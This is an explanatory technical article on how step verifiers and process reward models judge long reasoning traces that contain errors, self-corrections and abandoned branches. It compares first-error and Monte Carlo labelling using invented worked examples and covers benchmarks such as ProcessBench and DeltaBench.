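# Verifying long reasoning traces that contain errors, corrections and abandoned attempts

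## Reasoning traces and step verifiers

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out long working, called the *reasoning trace*, before it answers. It then writes the *final solution*, the ordered write-up that the user reads. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released a few months later, made this design familiar. Verifying the reasoning means checking whether it is sound. People do this to pick the best of several answers, to steer a search, or to decide what to reward in training. The first verification tools date from before reasoning models, when a model typically wrote only a few tidy steps.

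### What the model writes and what outsiders see

Traces from OpenAI's current models range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, according to the company's developer guide. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that do not work. It then uses this material to write its answer.

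Few people outside the company that runs a model read its raw reasoning trace. OpenAI tells developers how many reasoning tokens a request used but does not return their text. An earlier edition of its guide *Reasoning models*, from the time of GPT-5.5, says developers can request a summary of the reasoning. Google also provides "thought summaries" in place of the raw text. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, the default on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. No Anthropic setting returns the raw text. On several models, requests to include the reasoning in the answer may be refused.

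Models with downloadable weights are the exception, because anyone who runs one can read the whole trace. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, write their raw chain of thought (the older name for step-by-step reasoning text) to a channel called "analysis" and their answer to a channel called "final", according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

One might verify any of three texts: the raw trace, the provider's summary of it, or the final solution. The summary is a poor substitute for the trace. Anthropic commits to preserving the key ideas, but not every slip and correction. Its sample summary for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 gives a few clean lines of Euclid's algorithm, and a reader cannot tell whether the model first got a remainder wrong and then fixed it. Outside researchers who want to check whole traces have to use open models.

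### The moves inside a trace

*Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of long reasoning, describes older model output as a chain of logical steps with three restrictions. The chain is short, each step leads only to the next one, and no step occurs twice. Long traces relax all three restrictions, since they have far more steps, branch, and return to earlier points. The survey divides returning into feedback, in which the model judges what it has written, and refinement, in which it changes something as a result.

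*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its labelling screen with a problem about a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator. The trace below is invented.

| Step | Content | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the numerator be x. | Forward derivation |
| 2 | The denominator is 7 − 3x. | Forward derivation, with an error |
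| 3 | x/(7 − 3x) = 2/5, so x = 14/11. | Forward derivation from the error |
| 4 | That is not a whole number. Reread the question. | Reflection |
| 5 | "7 less than" three times x means 3x − 7. | Repair |
| 6 | Perhaps list fractions equal to 2/5 instead: 2/5, 4/10, 6/15. None fits so far. | Change of approach, then an abandoned branch |
| 7 | Back to the equation: 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. | Forward derivation |
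| 8 | Check: 14/35 = 2/5. | Reflection that changes nothing |

*Forward derivation* draws a new result from earlier ones. A *reflection* is a passage in which the model re-examines something it has already written. Steps 4 and 8 are both reflections, but only step 4 leads to a change. A *repair* is a later step that corrects an earlier error or replaces the approach that contained it. An *abandoned branch* is a line of reasoning that the model drops and whose results the answer does not use. A *standing error* is one that the model never repairs and that the answer still depends on. The slip in step 2 would have been a standing error if the model had stopped at step 3 and answered 14/11. The final solution for this trace would probably contain steps 1, 5 and 7, and perhaps the check.

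Some models verify their work and backtrack more often than others. Chen and colleagues cite work by Gandhi and others in which Qwen models already did both, while Llama models did not and had to be trained on examples first.

There is also some evidence that models can learn from wrong turns. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) described reasoning as a tree whose root is the problem and whose leaves are right or wrong conclusions. An ordinary worked solution is a single path from the root to a correct leaf. They trained models either on such paths or on the whole exploration, including its mistakes and corrections. With only 327 training examples, models trained on the whole exploration did better by 8.4% and 8.0% on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, for two differently fine-tuned versions of one small model. The experiment was small, and the researchers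 were guessing at how o1 worked because OpenAI had not released its complete outputs.

### What a step verifier does

The simplest way to check a piece of reasoning is to compare its final answer with a known correct one. This takes little effort, but it only works when the correct answer is known, and it doesn't check the steps that led to the answer. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions from twelve open models. On hard problems, a right answer was weak evidence of right reasoning. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share containing a faulty step was 3.5% on GSM8K, which has grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two consist mostly of olympiad-level problems. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates will not carry over to current ones.

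A model can learn to estimate whether an answer is right when no reference is at hand. The usual name for such a model is an *outcome reward model*, and it gives one score to the whole solution. A *step verifier*, or *process reward model* (PRM), gives a score or a verdict to each step. In its standard form it reads the problem x and the steps up to the current one, s₁ to sₜ, and outputs a number between 0 and 1:

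rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ))

Here f is the language model with a scoring output, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss −yₜ log rₜ − (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ), where the label yₜ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. The loss is small when rₜ is close to the label and grows quickly as rₜ approaches the opposite label.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the discriminative kind. A generative verifier writes a critique of the step before giving its verdict, and the score is often the probability it assigns to "yes" relative to "no". Both kinds need training for the task. A *critic model*, by contrast, is a general language model prompted to find the errors in a piece of reasoning.

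Comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are treated as independent probabilities. Others take the lowest score. For ten steps that each score 0.95, the product is about 0.60, while the minimum is 0.95.

### Where the labels come from

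The yₜ in the formula above has to come from somewhere, and there are two main sources. (Many newer datasets mix them.)

First, people can label the steps. Lightman and colleagues paid labellers to judge each step of solutions to MATH problems written by a model from the GPT-4 family. A step was positive if it was correct, reasonable and made progress, neutral if it was correct and easy to check but led nowhere, and negative otherwise. Labellers knew the right final answer but did not see a worked solution, so that they would not favour one route to it. Before starting, each had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current verifier rated highly, reasoning that it must have misjudged at least one step in each. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

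The resulting step verifier outperformed two other methods in one test on recent science exams and mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question. The step verifier chose a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote over the final answers. The two reward models were trained on different data, but a smaller experiment with matched data also favoured step labels.

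Labels that locate the error in a solution are expensive and hard to produce, even for experts. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and gave them reference solutions. They kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed, and discarded about 30%. The first three annotators agreed on the error's location in fewer than half of the retained Omni-MATH solutions that contained one.

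The second source replaces the annotator with sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimated that potential as follows:

1. Take a solution and cut it off after the step in question.
2. Let a second model, the "completer", finish the solution from there N times. They used N = 8.
3. Compare each of the N final answers with the known correct one.
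4. Set the label. The soft version is the fraction of continuations that end correctly. The hard version is 1 if at least one does, and 0 otherwise.

The result is called a *Monte Carlo label*, after the general term for estimating a quantity by random sampling. The method requires problems with known answers but no annotators, and it produced labels for roughly 440,000 solutions. The researchers trained on the hard version because it fitted a standard training pipeline. When their verifier chose among 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, accuracy was 44.5% with LLaMA2-70B as the solver, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model. With DeepSeek-67B as the solver, the accuracies were 47.0% and 45.3%, respectively.

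However, a Monte Carlo label measures whether the completer can reach the right answer from a step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. In step 2 of the example, the denominator is wrong. If the completer corrects the slip in three of its eight continuations, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, even though the step is false. A correct step can also be labelled 0 if the problem is so hard that the completer fails every time. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their definition introduces some noise, but found that the labels still trained a useful verifier.

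### Why labelling stopped at the first error

Human labels of this period usually follow *first-error labelling*, in which steps count as correct up to the first mistake and everything after it counts as wrong or gets no label. In most of PRM800K, labelling ended at the first negative step. ProcessBench similarly requires the verifier under test to give the position of the earliest error, or −1 if there is none.

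There were good reasons to stop labelling at the first mistake. One is that later steps may or may not count as "correct", depending on what one means by the word. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a solution arrives at x = 2 where the right value is 3, and then continues with valid algebra. Lightman and colleagues also wanted a fair comparison with outcome labels, and labels beyond the first mistake would have given the step verifier an even larger information advantage. They wanted to keep costs down too, since judging a solution without relying on its final answer already means looking for its first mistake. In an early phase of the project, labellers could write their own step when every candidate was bad and continue from there, which often led to long solutions that took a lot of time and constant supervision.

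The convention also suited the short solutions it was applied to. The ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps, depending on problem difficulty, and even in the hardest sets fewer than one in ten has 15 steps or more. Wang and colleagues trained their models on sequences of at most 512 tokens. Text this short leaves little room for a model to notice a mistake, go back and fix it, so the first error usually went uncorrected. The same rule would discard everything after step 2 of the invented trace above, including the repair and the derivation of the right answer.

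### How to measure a verifier

Research on verifiers often uses best-of-N, precision, recall and F1. *Best-of-N* means sampling N answers to a question and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. The verifier is then judged by how often the chosen answer is right. *Precision* is the share of flagged steps that are errors. *Recall* is the share of errors that the verifier flags. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

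In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues define F1 as the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions that contain an error and one on solutions that do not, rather than the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall. A verifier that passes every solution scores zero because its accuracy on the faulty solutions is zero.

### The decisions in verifying a trace

Anyone verifying a long trace has to make several decisions, roughly in this order. They must decide what counts as an error when a later step may undo it, and how to test a verifier on such traces before relying on it. They must then choose whether to check the final solution, the trace or both. Checking the final solution may be easier, but they need to know what a correct one can leave out. To check the trace, they need labels that give credit for a repair and a way to tell whether the model repaired every error it made. They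 can also score both texts and combine the results. Finally, they must decide whether to use the scores to select answers and guide a search or to reward the model in training.

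## Why first-error labels misjudge a trace that corrects itself

In the two invented traces below, a model counts the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The correct answer is 40. The traces share their first four steps, including an error in step 3, which counts the multiples of 10 twice by adding the multiples of 2 to the multiples of 5. In trace A, the model notices the error and corrects the total. In trace B, it writes something that looks like a check but examines nothing, and it answers 30.

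| Step | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 50 multiples of 2. | Same |
| 2 | There are 20 multiples of 5. | Same |
| 3 | So 70 are divisible by 2 or 5. | Same |
| 4 | So 30 are divisible by neither. | Same |
| 5 | Wait, I counted the 10 multiples of 10 twice. | Wait, let me double-check. Yes, that looks right. |
| 6 | So 60 are divisible by 2 or 5. | The answer is 30. |
| 7 | So 40 are divisible by neither. | |

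The model corrects the error in trace A but not in trace B. A useful verifier should accept trace A and reject trace B, but first-error labels give it almost no information for learning to tell them apart.

### Both traces get the same labels

First-error labelling either marks the steps after the first mistake as wrong, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes, or leaves them out. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) left them out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* on the grounds that "their validity becomes irrelevant after an error occurs".

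Here is what each variant does to the two traces (1 is correct, 0 is incorrect, and a dash means no label):

| Variant | Trace | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later steps count as wrong | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later steps count as wrong | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Later steps dropped | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Later steps dropped | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | |

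Dropping the later steps makes the training data from the two traces identical. The verifier is then never trained on a correct step that follows an incorrect one, though real traces contain many. The other variant does more damage because it trains the verifier to reject steps 5 to 7 of trace A, which are true. The discovery that the multiples of 10 were counted twice gets the same label as the empty check in trace B.

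The loss grows with the length of the trace. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of first errors came early, often within the first four steps on the easier problem sets. A short solution has few steps left after that point. But if a 200-step trace has its first error in step 4, first-error labeling either leaves the remaining 196 steps unlabeled or marks them wrong.

### A lowest-step score cannot separate them

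Suppose a verifier has somehow learned to judge each step well. It scores the seven steps of trace A at 0.95, 0.95, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. These scores are low for the error in step 3 and high for the repair.

A standard step verifier scores each step without access to later ones, so it must give the first four steps of trace B the same scores as those of trace A: 0.95, 0.95, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose it scores trace B's last two steps 0.5 and 0.1. If a solution's score is its lowest step score, as in *Math-Shepherd*, both traces get 0.1. High scores on steps 5 to 7 cannot raise trace A's score, because adding steps never raises a minimum.

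Multiplying the scores doesn't solve the problem either. The product ranks the two traces correctly here, at about 0.006 for trace A and 0.0005 for trace B. But if the verifier mistook trace B's double-check for a real one and scored its last two steps at 0.9 each, trace B's product would be 0.007 and it would rank higher. Part of its advantage would come from being one step shorter. Lightman and colleagues noted that the product slightly favours solutions with fewer steps. The effect is larger in long traces, since 200 steps that each score 0.99 have a product of only 0.13.

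Best-of-N also ranks trace A against other candidates. A vague seven-step solution that scores 0.6 on every step has a minimum of 0.6 and a product of 0.028. It ranks above trace A on both measures, even if its answer is wrong.

With short solutions, it hardly mattered which rule was used to combine the step scores. When Lightman and colleagues picked from 1,860 solutions per problem, taking the product of the scores gave 78.2% correct answers and taking the minimum gave 77.6%. One alternative is to use only the last step's score, which would separate trace A (0.95) from trace B (0.1). This works only if that score reflects whether every earlier error has been dealt with, which a verifier doesn't learn from first-error labels.

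### The weakest-link assumption

The minimum, the product and the first-error label all rest on the idea that a chain of reasoning is as strong as its weakest link. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state it formally. They count a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. They then label prefixes, meaning the question plus the first t steps, rather than single steps. Write eₜ = 1 if the prefix up to step t contains an error and eₜ = 0 if it does not. Then

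eₜ₊₁ ≥ eₜ

because adding steps to a faulty prefix leaves the fault in it. For a trace of T steps it follows that

e_T = max(e₁, …, e_T)

so one faulty prefix makes the whole trace faulty.

So far this is true by definition. Jia and colleagues make a substantive claim when they connect e_T to the final answer. They want to train a step verifier without step labels, knowing only which answers are right, so they treat a wrong answer as a sign that some prefix contains an error and a right answer as a sign that none does.

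Trace A breaks the connection. Its values are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, so e₇ = 1 and the answer should be wrong, but the trace's answer, 40, is correct. If we redefine eₜ to count only errors on which the reasoning still depends, the values become 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The last value now matches the correct answer, but the inequality fails because the sequence falls from 1 to 0 at step 5. For a trace with a repair, eₜ cannot both satisfy the inequality and match the final answer.

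In training under the rule of Jia and colleagues, the verifier is trained to pass every prefix of trace A because its answer is right, including the prefix that ends with the false total of 70. It is also trained to find an error somewhere in trace B because that answer is wrong. Since the first four steps of the two traces are word for word the same, the verifier can do both only by passing all four and placing the error at step 5 or 6 of trace B, which is the wrong location.

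Jia and colleagues are open about this limit. Their main analysis covers only reasoning without self-correction, and an appendix concedes that a later step may correct an earlier mistake, which violates the principle in its sequential form. (The appendix also sketches a version for graphs of claims, from which retracted claims disappear.)

They did test a related problem by replacing up to 20% of the correct solutions in their training set with faulty ones that were still labelled "correct". The average F1 on ProcessBench fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. However, the solutions came from PRM800K, where most faulty solutions stop at the first error. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates some mislabelled errors, but it shows little about traces in which the model later corrects its errors.

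### How much existing verifiers lose

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, measured the effect on three published step verifiers. They built two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. The solutions in the first set had no wrong steps, while those in the second had wrong steps that the model later corrected. The table gives the share of solutions each verifier recognised as correct.

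| Verifier | No errors | Errors, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

All three scored lower on the corrected solutions, by 10 to 52 points. The test contains no solution like trace B, so a verifier that accepted everything would score 1.00 on both sets. The Qwen verifier's score of 0.88 alone therefore doesn't prove that it recognizes repairs.

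A second test by Yang and colleagues suggests that leniency is part of the explanation. They labelled the steps of 800 solutions by combining o1's judgements with manual annotation, then checked which steps each verifier passed. The Qwen verifier passed 97% of the correct steps, but only 63% of the steps it passed were correct. Skywork's verifier was too strict. It passed only 35% of the correct steps, though 94% of the steps it passed were correct.

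The labels are only part of the problem. Yang and colleagues trained their own verifier on the Math-Shepherd data, and it passed 99% of the correct steps, while the published Math-Shepherd verifier passed 38%. The two verifiers erred in opposite directions despite being trained on the same kind of labels, so the base model, the training and the cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect" must also matter a good deal. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose labeling later steps by whether they build on the error or end it.

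### Monte Carlo labels have the opposite fault

First-error labels mark the steps after a mistake as wrong, even those that correct it. Monte Carlo labels depend on what happens after a step, so they tend to mark a mistake as correct if the trace later recovers from it.

Take step 3 of the example, the false total of 70. Under the hard rule, it counts as correct if at least one of the completer's eight continuations reaches 40. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the step gets the label "correct" is

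1 − (1 − p)⁸

A false step counts as correct if at least one of eight completions repairs the error. If the completer repairs it 70% of the time, the probability of this is 1 − 0.3⁸, or about 0.9999. If the completer repairs it only 2% of the time, the probability is about 0.15, even though the step is equally false.

More sampling makes this worse:

| Chance that a continuation succeeds | "Correct" with 8 continuations | "Correct" with 32 continuations |
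|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 70% | 0.9999 | Practically 1 |

The soft label does at least approach a fixed value, p, as the number of samples grows. But p depends on the completer, so the false step would get about 0.7 from the first completer and 0.02 from the second. The soft label also doesn't show why continuations succeed or fail. A false step that the completer repairs one time in ten gets the same label as a true step in a problem so hard that the completer finishes it one time in ten.

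The fault also affects binary search, a popular way to save computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the first error in a wrong solution. It tests continuations from the midpoint, then searches the later half if any of them succeeds and the earlier half if none does. In trace B, the first test might come after step 3. A completer that is good at repairs will reach 40 from there, so the search moves to the last three steps and can no longer find the real error, which is in the first three.

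*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the distortion in practice by comparing hard Monte Carlo labels with the human labels of PRM800K. With a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the completer, 61% of the labels agreed. Larger completers did not help much. One with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, slightly less than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

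They then had another model read each successful continuation, and counted it as a failure if that model judged that it had succeeded by correcting the step under test. For the 7-billion-parameter completer, agreement rose to 68% or 71%, depending on which model did the reading. That removes roughly a fifth to a quarter of the wrong labels. Self-correction therefore causes some of the errors in these labels, but either most of the disagreement has other causes or the reading model missed many corrections. PRM800K consists of ordinary solutions written before reasoning models existed, and self-correction probably does more harm with completers that check their own work at length. Even so, using the filter in training raised a verifier's average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3.

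Other comparisons also suggest that the labels depend heavily on which model completes the solutions. Yang and colleagues labelled the same 1,000 solutions using two completion models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, and the labels matched for only 79% of the steps. Agreement fell as the solutions got longer, so the labels may be even less consistent on long traces.

### One label, three questions

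Behind these faults lies a confusion about what a step label means. It could answer any of three questions:

- Is this step true?
- Will the answer come out right?
- Is the reasoning so far sound, in the sense that it no longer depends on any error?

In a short solution without repairs, judgments about whether a step is true, whether the reasoning is sound and whether the final answer is right mostly agree, because a false step makes the reasoning unsound and usually leads to a wrong answer. ProcessBench showed exceptions, in which the final answer was right despite faulty steps. In a long trace, these judgments can differ. Suppose trace B had an extra step just after step 4, "There are 10 multiples of 10," and the model drew no conclusion from it. That step would be true, but the reasoning would still be unsound because the total of 70 would remain uncorrected.

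The table assumes a completer that repairs the error 70% of the time, and it uses the variant of first-error labelling that counts later steps as wrong.

| Step | True? | Sound so far? | Right answer likely? | First-error label | Probable hard Monte Carlo label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, both traces | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Step 3, both traces | No | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Step 5, trace A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |
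| Added step, trace B | Yes | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Step 6, trace B | No | No | No | 0 | 0 |

The Monte Carlo column matches the question about the final answer. Zhang and colleagues make the same point in reinforcement learning terms: a step verifier should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas a *value model* predicts future success; Monte Carlo labels train a value model, which people then use as a step verifier. No single question matches the first-error column in every row. That column records whether an error has occurred yet, which is the same as "sound so far" only until the model corrects an error.

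One experiment shows that the difference matters even for ordinary solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers of the same type on Monte Carlo labels for 860,000 solutions and on the human labels of PRM800K, about 264,000 samples. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can locate the first error, human labels gave a much higher average F1, 56.5 against 40.1. In best-of-8 selection, which is scored only on final answers, Monte Carlo labels did slightly better, with 65.9% against 64.9%. This one-point difference is weak evidence, especially as a simple majority vote got 66.2%, and the two training sets contained different problems. Still, we would expect this result if the two kinds of label measure different things.

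Zhang and colleagues also had a large language model judge the steps of the same 860,000 solutions. They kept only the solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the total.

### Where first-error labels are still the right choice

First-error labelling is still reasonable in the setting it was designed for. Up to and including the first error, "is this step true?" and "is the reasoning so far sound?" have the same answer, which is yes before the error and no at the error. The answers can differ only after that, so a labeller who stops at the first error avoids the difficult cases. Stopping there loses little when checking a proof, because a proof claims that each line follows from the ones before it, and one invalid line is enough to reject it as written, whatever comes later.

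First-error labels also take less work to produce. If the first error in a 200-step solution is in step 12, a person has to judge only 12 steps. Binary search needs about eight tests to find an error among 200 steps, while labeling every step separately needs 200. The saving is considerable, since Yang and colleagues spent about 23,000 GPU hours on Monte Carlo labels for nearly a million steps, with eight continuations per step.

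First-error labels work for linear solutions. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, human first-error labels did best at locating errors, with less than a third as many samples as the Monte Carlo labels. The weakest-link assumption has also been productive for these solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter model and no step labels, the method of Jia and colleagues reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the best rival they trained on the same model. However, ProcessBench favours such methods because its task is to find the first error, which is what they learn to do.

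A final solution is often linear even when the trace that led to it was not. For trace A, it would probably read "50 + 20 − 10 = 60 integers are divisible by 2 or 5, so 100 − 60 = 40 are divisible by neither." If the model made an error in writing this, no later step would correct it, so a first-error label would be accurate.

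## Testing step verifiers on long traces

One can measure a step verifier's reliability by running it on reasoning whose errors people have already located and counting the verifier's mistakes. Several public tests are available, but they differ in how long the reasoning is, where its errors come from and what counts as a correct verdict, so a verifier can do well on one test and still misjudge long traces.

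### Tests made of short solutions

ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can locate the first error in each of 3,400 solutions. For both counting traces in the previous section, the correct answer would be step 3, even though the model corrects the error in trace A and leaves it in trace B. A verifier that recognised the correction and passed trace A would be marked wrong.

Language models can now do well on the easier half of ProcessBench, which draws on GSM8K and MATH. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports a trial of a language-model judge on 200 solutions from this half. The judge named the exact step of the first error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and passed 97 of 100 clean ones, which gives an F1 of about 0.91. The researchers then ran the judge on 3,873 new solutions from four open models. The judge flagged an error in 231 of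 the 2,052 solutions with a correct final answer. The researchers labelled all 231 as off track from that error onwards, so the label did not distinguish solutions where two mistakes cancelled out from those where the model recovered by finding another derivation.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) labels every step, including those after the first error. Its creators had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of error. The 6,216 test cases average 13.4 steps, about two of them faulty. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved over 92% of the changes. People scored 83.8 on the test, and the best model, a Gemini 2 reasoning model, scored 68.8.

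The test has nine categories, such as steps that contradict each other and steps that overlook a necessary condition. None of them involves an error that the solution later corrects. Two categories treat redundant steps and reasoning that loops back to an earlier step as faults, though both are common in long traces. When a model rechecks a result and finds it correct, the recheck could be deleted without harm, so a verifier that does well in these categories might mark down useful checking.

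### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a test built from 1,236 traces by the reasoning models QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Nearly half are about mathematics, and the rest cover programming, the natural sciences and general reasoning. The average trace has 4,418 tokens and the longest has 13,246.

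Splitting such a trace at every blank line produces more steps than people can reasonably label. GPT-4 therefore grouped the steps into sections, each dealing with one subtask, with an average of 16 sections per trace. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then answered four questions about each section:

- Does it try a new approach?
- Does it help to reach the right answer?
- Does it contain an error and, if so, where, and what would be correct?
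- Does it contain a reflection, and is the reflection correct?

Each trace had three annotators and two reviewers, and cost about $15 to label. To avoid paying for error-free traces, He and colleagues first checked the final answers automatically and selected traces with wrong answers. This makes sense for a test of error detection, but it leaves few traces that go wrong and then recover.

A critic model reads the whole trace and lists the faulty sections. A step verifier only produces scores, so He and colleagues needed a rule for turning low scores into verdicts. They flag a section if its score is below

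t = μ − σ

where μ is the mean of the verifier's scores across the dataset and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose μ is 0.80 and σ is 0.25, so that t is 0.55. For an invented trace with six sections, the rule might work out like this:

| Section | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Contains an error | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
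| Flagged | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

One of the two flagged sections is faulty, so precision is 0.5. The verifier found one of the two faulty sections, so recall is also 0.5, and so is F1. DeltaBench computes F1 for each trace and averages the results to get *macro-F1*. If the verifier missed the only error in a second trace, its F1 there would be 0 and its macro-F1 over the two traces would be 0.25.

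A second measure, *HitRate@k*, needs no cut-off. It takes the k sections with the lowest scores, Sₖ, and compares them with the set of faulty sections, E:

HitRate@k = |Sₖ ∩ E| / min(k, |E|)

The denominator is the largest number of errors that k picks could find. In the example, section 3 has the lowest score and is faulty, so HitRate@1 is 1. Sections 3 and 6 have the two lowest scores, but section 6 is not faulty, so HitRate@2 is 1/2. The three lowest-scoring sections include both faulty ones, so HitRate@3 is 1. This verifier ranks the sections fairly well, but the cut-off makes it miss section 4.

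Here are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Type | Recall | Precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step verifier | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step verifier | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Critic model | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Critic model | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic model | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | Critic model | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |

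These models are old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Even the best critic was wrong about more than 60% of the sections it flagged. A step verifier with ten times as many parameters did slightly worse than the smaller one. The reasoning models were no better at criticism than ordinary language models, partly because, as He et al. found, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview often failed to carry out the critique as asked. They also found that o1-preview tended to assume a trace was correct without examining it thoroughly.

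The critic models also did noticeably worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. Length affected the step verifiers less, probably because they score one section at a time, but they performed worse overall. Traces can now run to tens of thousands of tokens, so DeltaBench covers only the shorter end of the range.

### How much the cut-off matters

He and colleagues also tried a different cut-off, set at the 5% point of all the scores a verifier gave. This raised the smaller Qwen verifier's F1 from 29.2 to 46.5, above GPT-4-turbo's 40.8. The 5% can hardly refer to sections, because that would allow less than one flag per trace, too few for the reported recall of 74% at a precision of 40%. He and colleagues prefer their original rule, arguing that the alternative inflates a verifier's results by forcing it to flag a fixed share. But the original rule also depends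 on the verifier's scores on the test itself. DeltaBench therefore doesn't settle whether step verifiers or critic models were better in early 2025.

The ranking among the step verifiers, on the other hand, was the same under both rules. It differs sharply from their ranking on PRMBench:

| Step verifier | PRMBench | DeltaBench F1, original rule | DeltaBench F1, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 72B | 68.2 | 26.4 | 40.4 |
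| Qwen, 7B | 65.5 | 29.2 | 46.5 |
| Skywork, 7B | 65.1 | 2.2 | 23.5 |
| Skywork, 1.5B | 61.1 | 3.1 | 24.5 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 54.4 | 9.5 | 29.7 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 54.2 | 12.0 | 30.9 |

The larger Skywork verifier nearly ties with the smaller Qwen verifier on PRMBench but comes last on DeltaBench. The subject of the problems doesn't explain this, because the original rule gives the same order on DeltaBench's mathematics problems alone. Other possible explanations include the length of the traces, the use of sections instead of steps, and the difference between errors that a model makes by itself and errors that GPT-4o inserted on request. A good score on short solutions therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a verifier will do on long traces.

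Later papers score DeltaBench differently, so their figures are not comparable with those above. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey, lists GPT-4o's recall separately for correct and faulty steps. GPT-4o recognised 42.0% of the correct steps and 57.9% of the faulty ones, an average of 49.9%, while random guessing would average 50%. In the same table, GPT-4o has an F1 of 79.2 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench.

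### What DeltaBench leaves out

DeltaBench labels reflections, and about 68% of them were useless, meaning that they did not lead to the right answer. The share is probably lower among traces that end correctly, since the annotators worked mainly on traces with wrong answers. Still, the figure is a good reason not to assume that every "wait" marks a correction.

However, these labels do not affect a verifier's score, which depends only on whether it flags the faulty sections. A section that corrects an earlier mistake is scored like any other correct section, and the verifier does not have to judge whether the earlier mistake still affects the answer. A verifier could therefore find every error in DeltaBench without being able to tell which ones the model had corrected.

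The test by Yang and colleagues comes closer, since it includes solutions in which the model makes a mistake and recovers. All three verifiers accepted fewer of these than of the error-free solutions. But every answer in the test is right, so a verifier would get a perfect score if it accepted everything, or if it ignored the reasoning, solved the problem itself and compared the answers.

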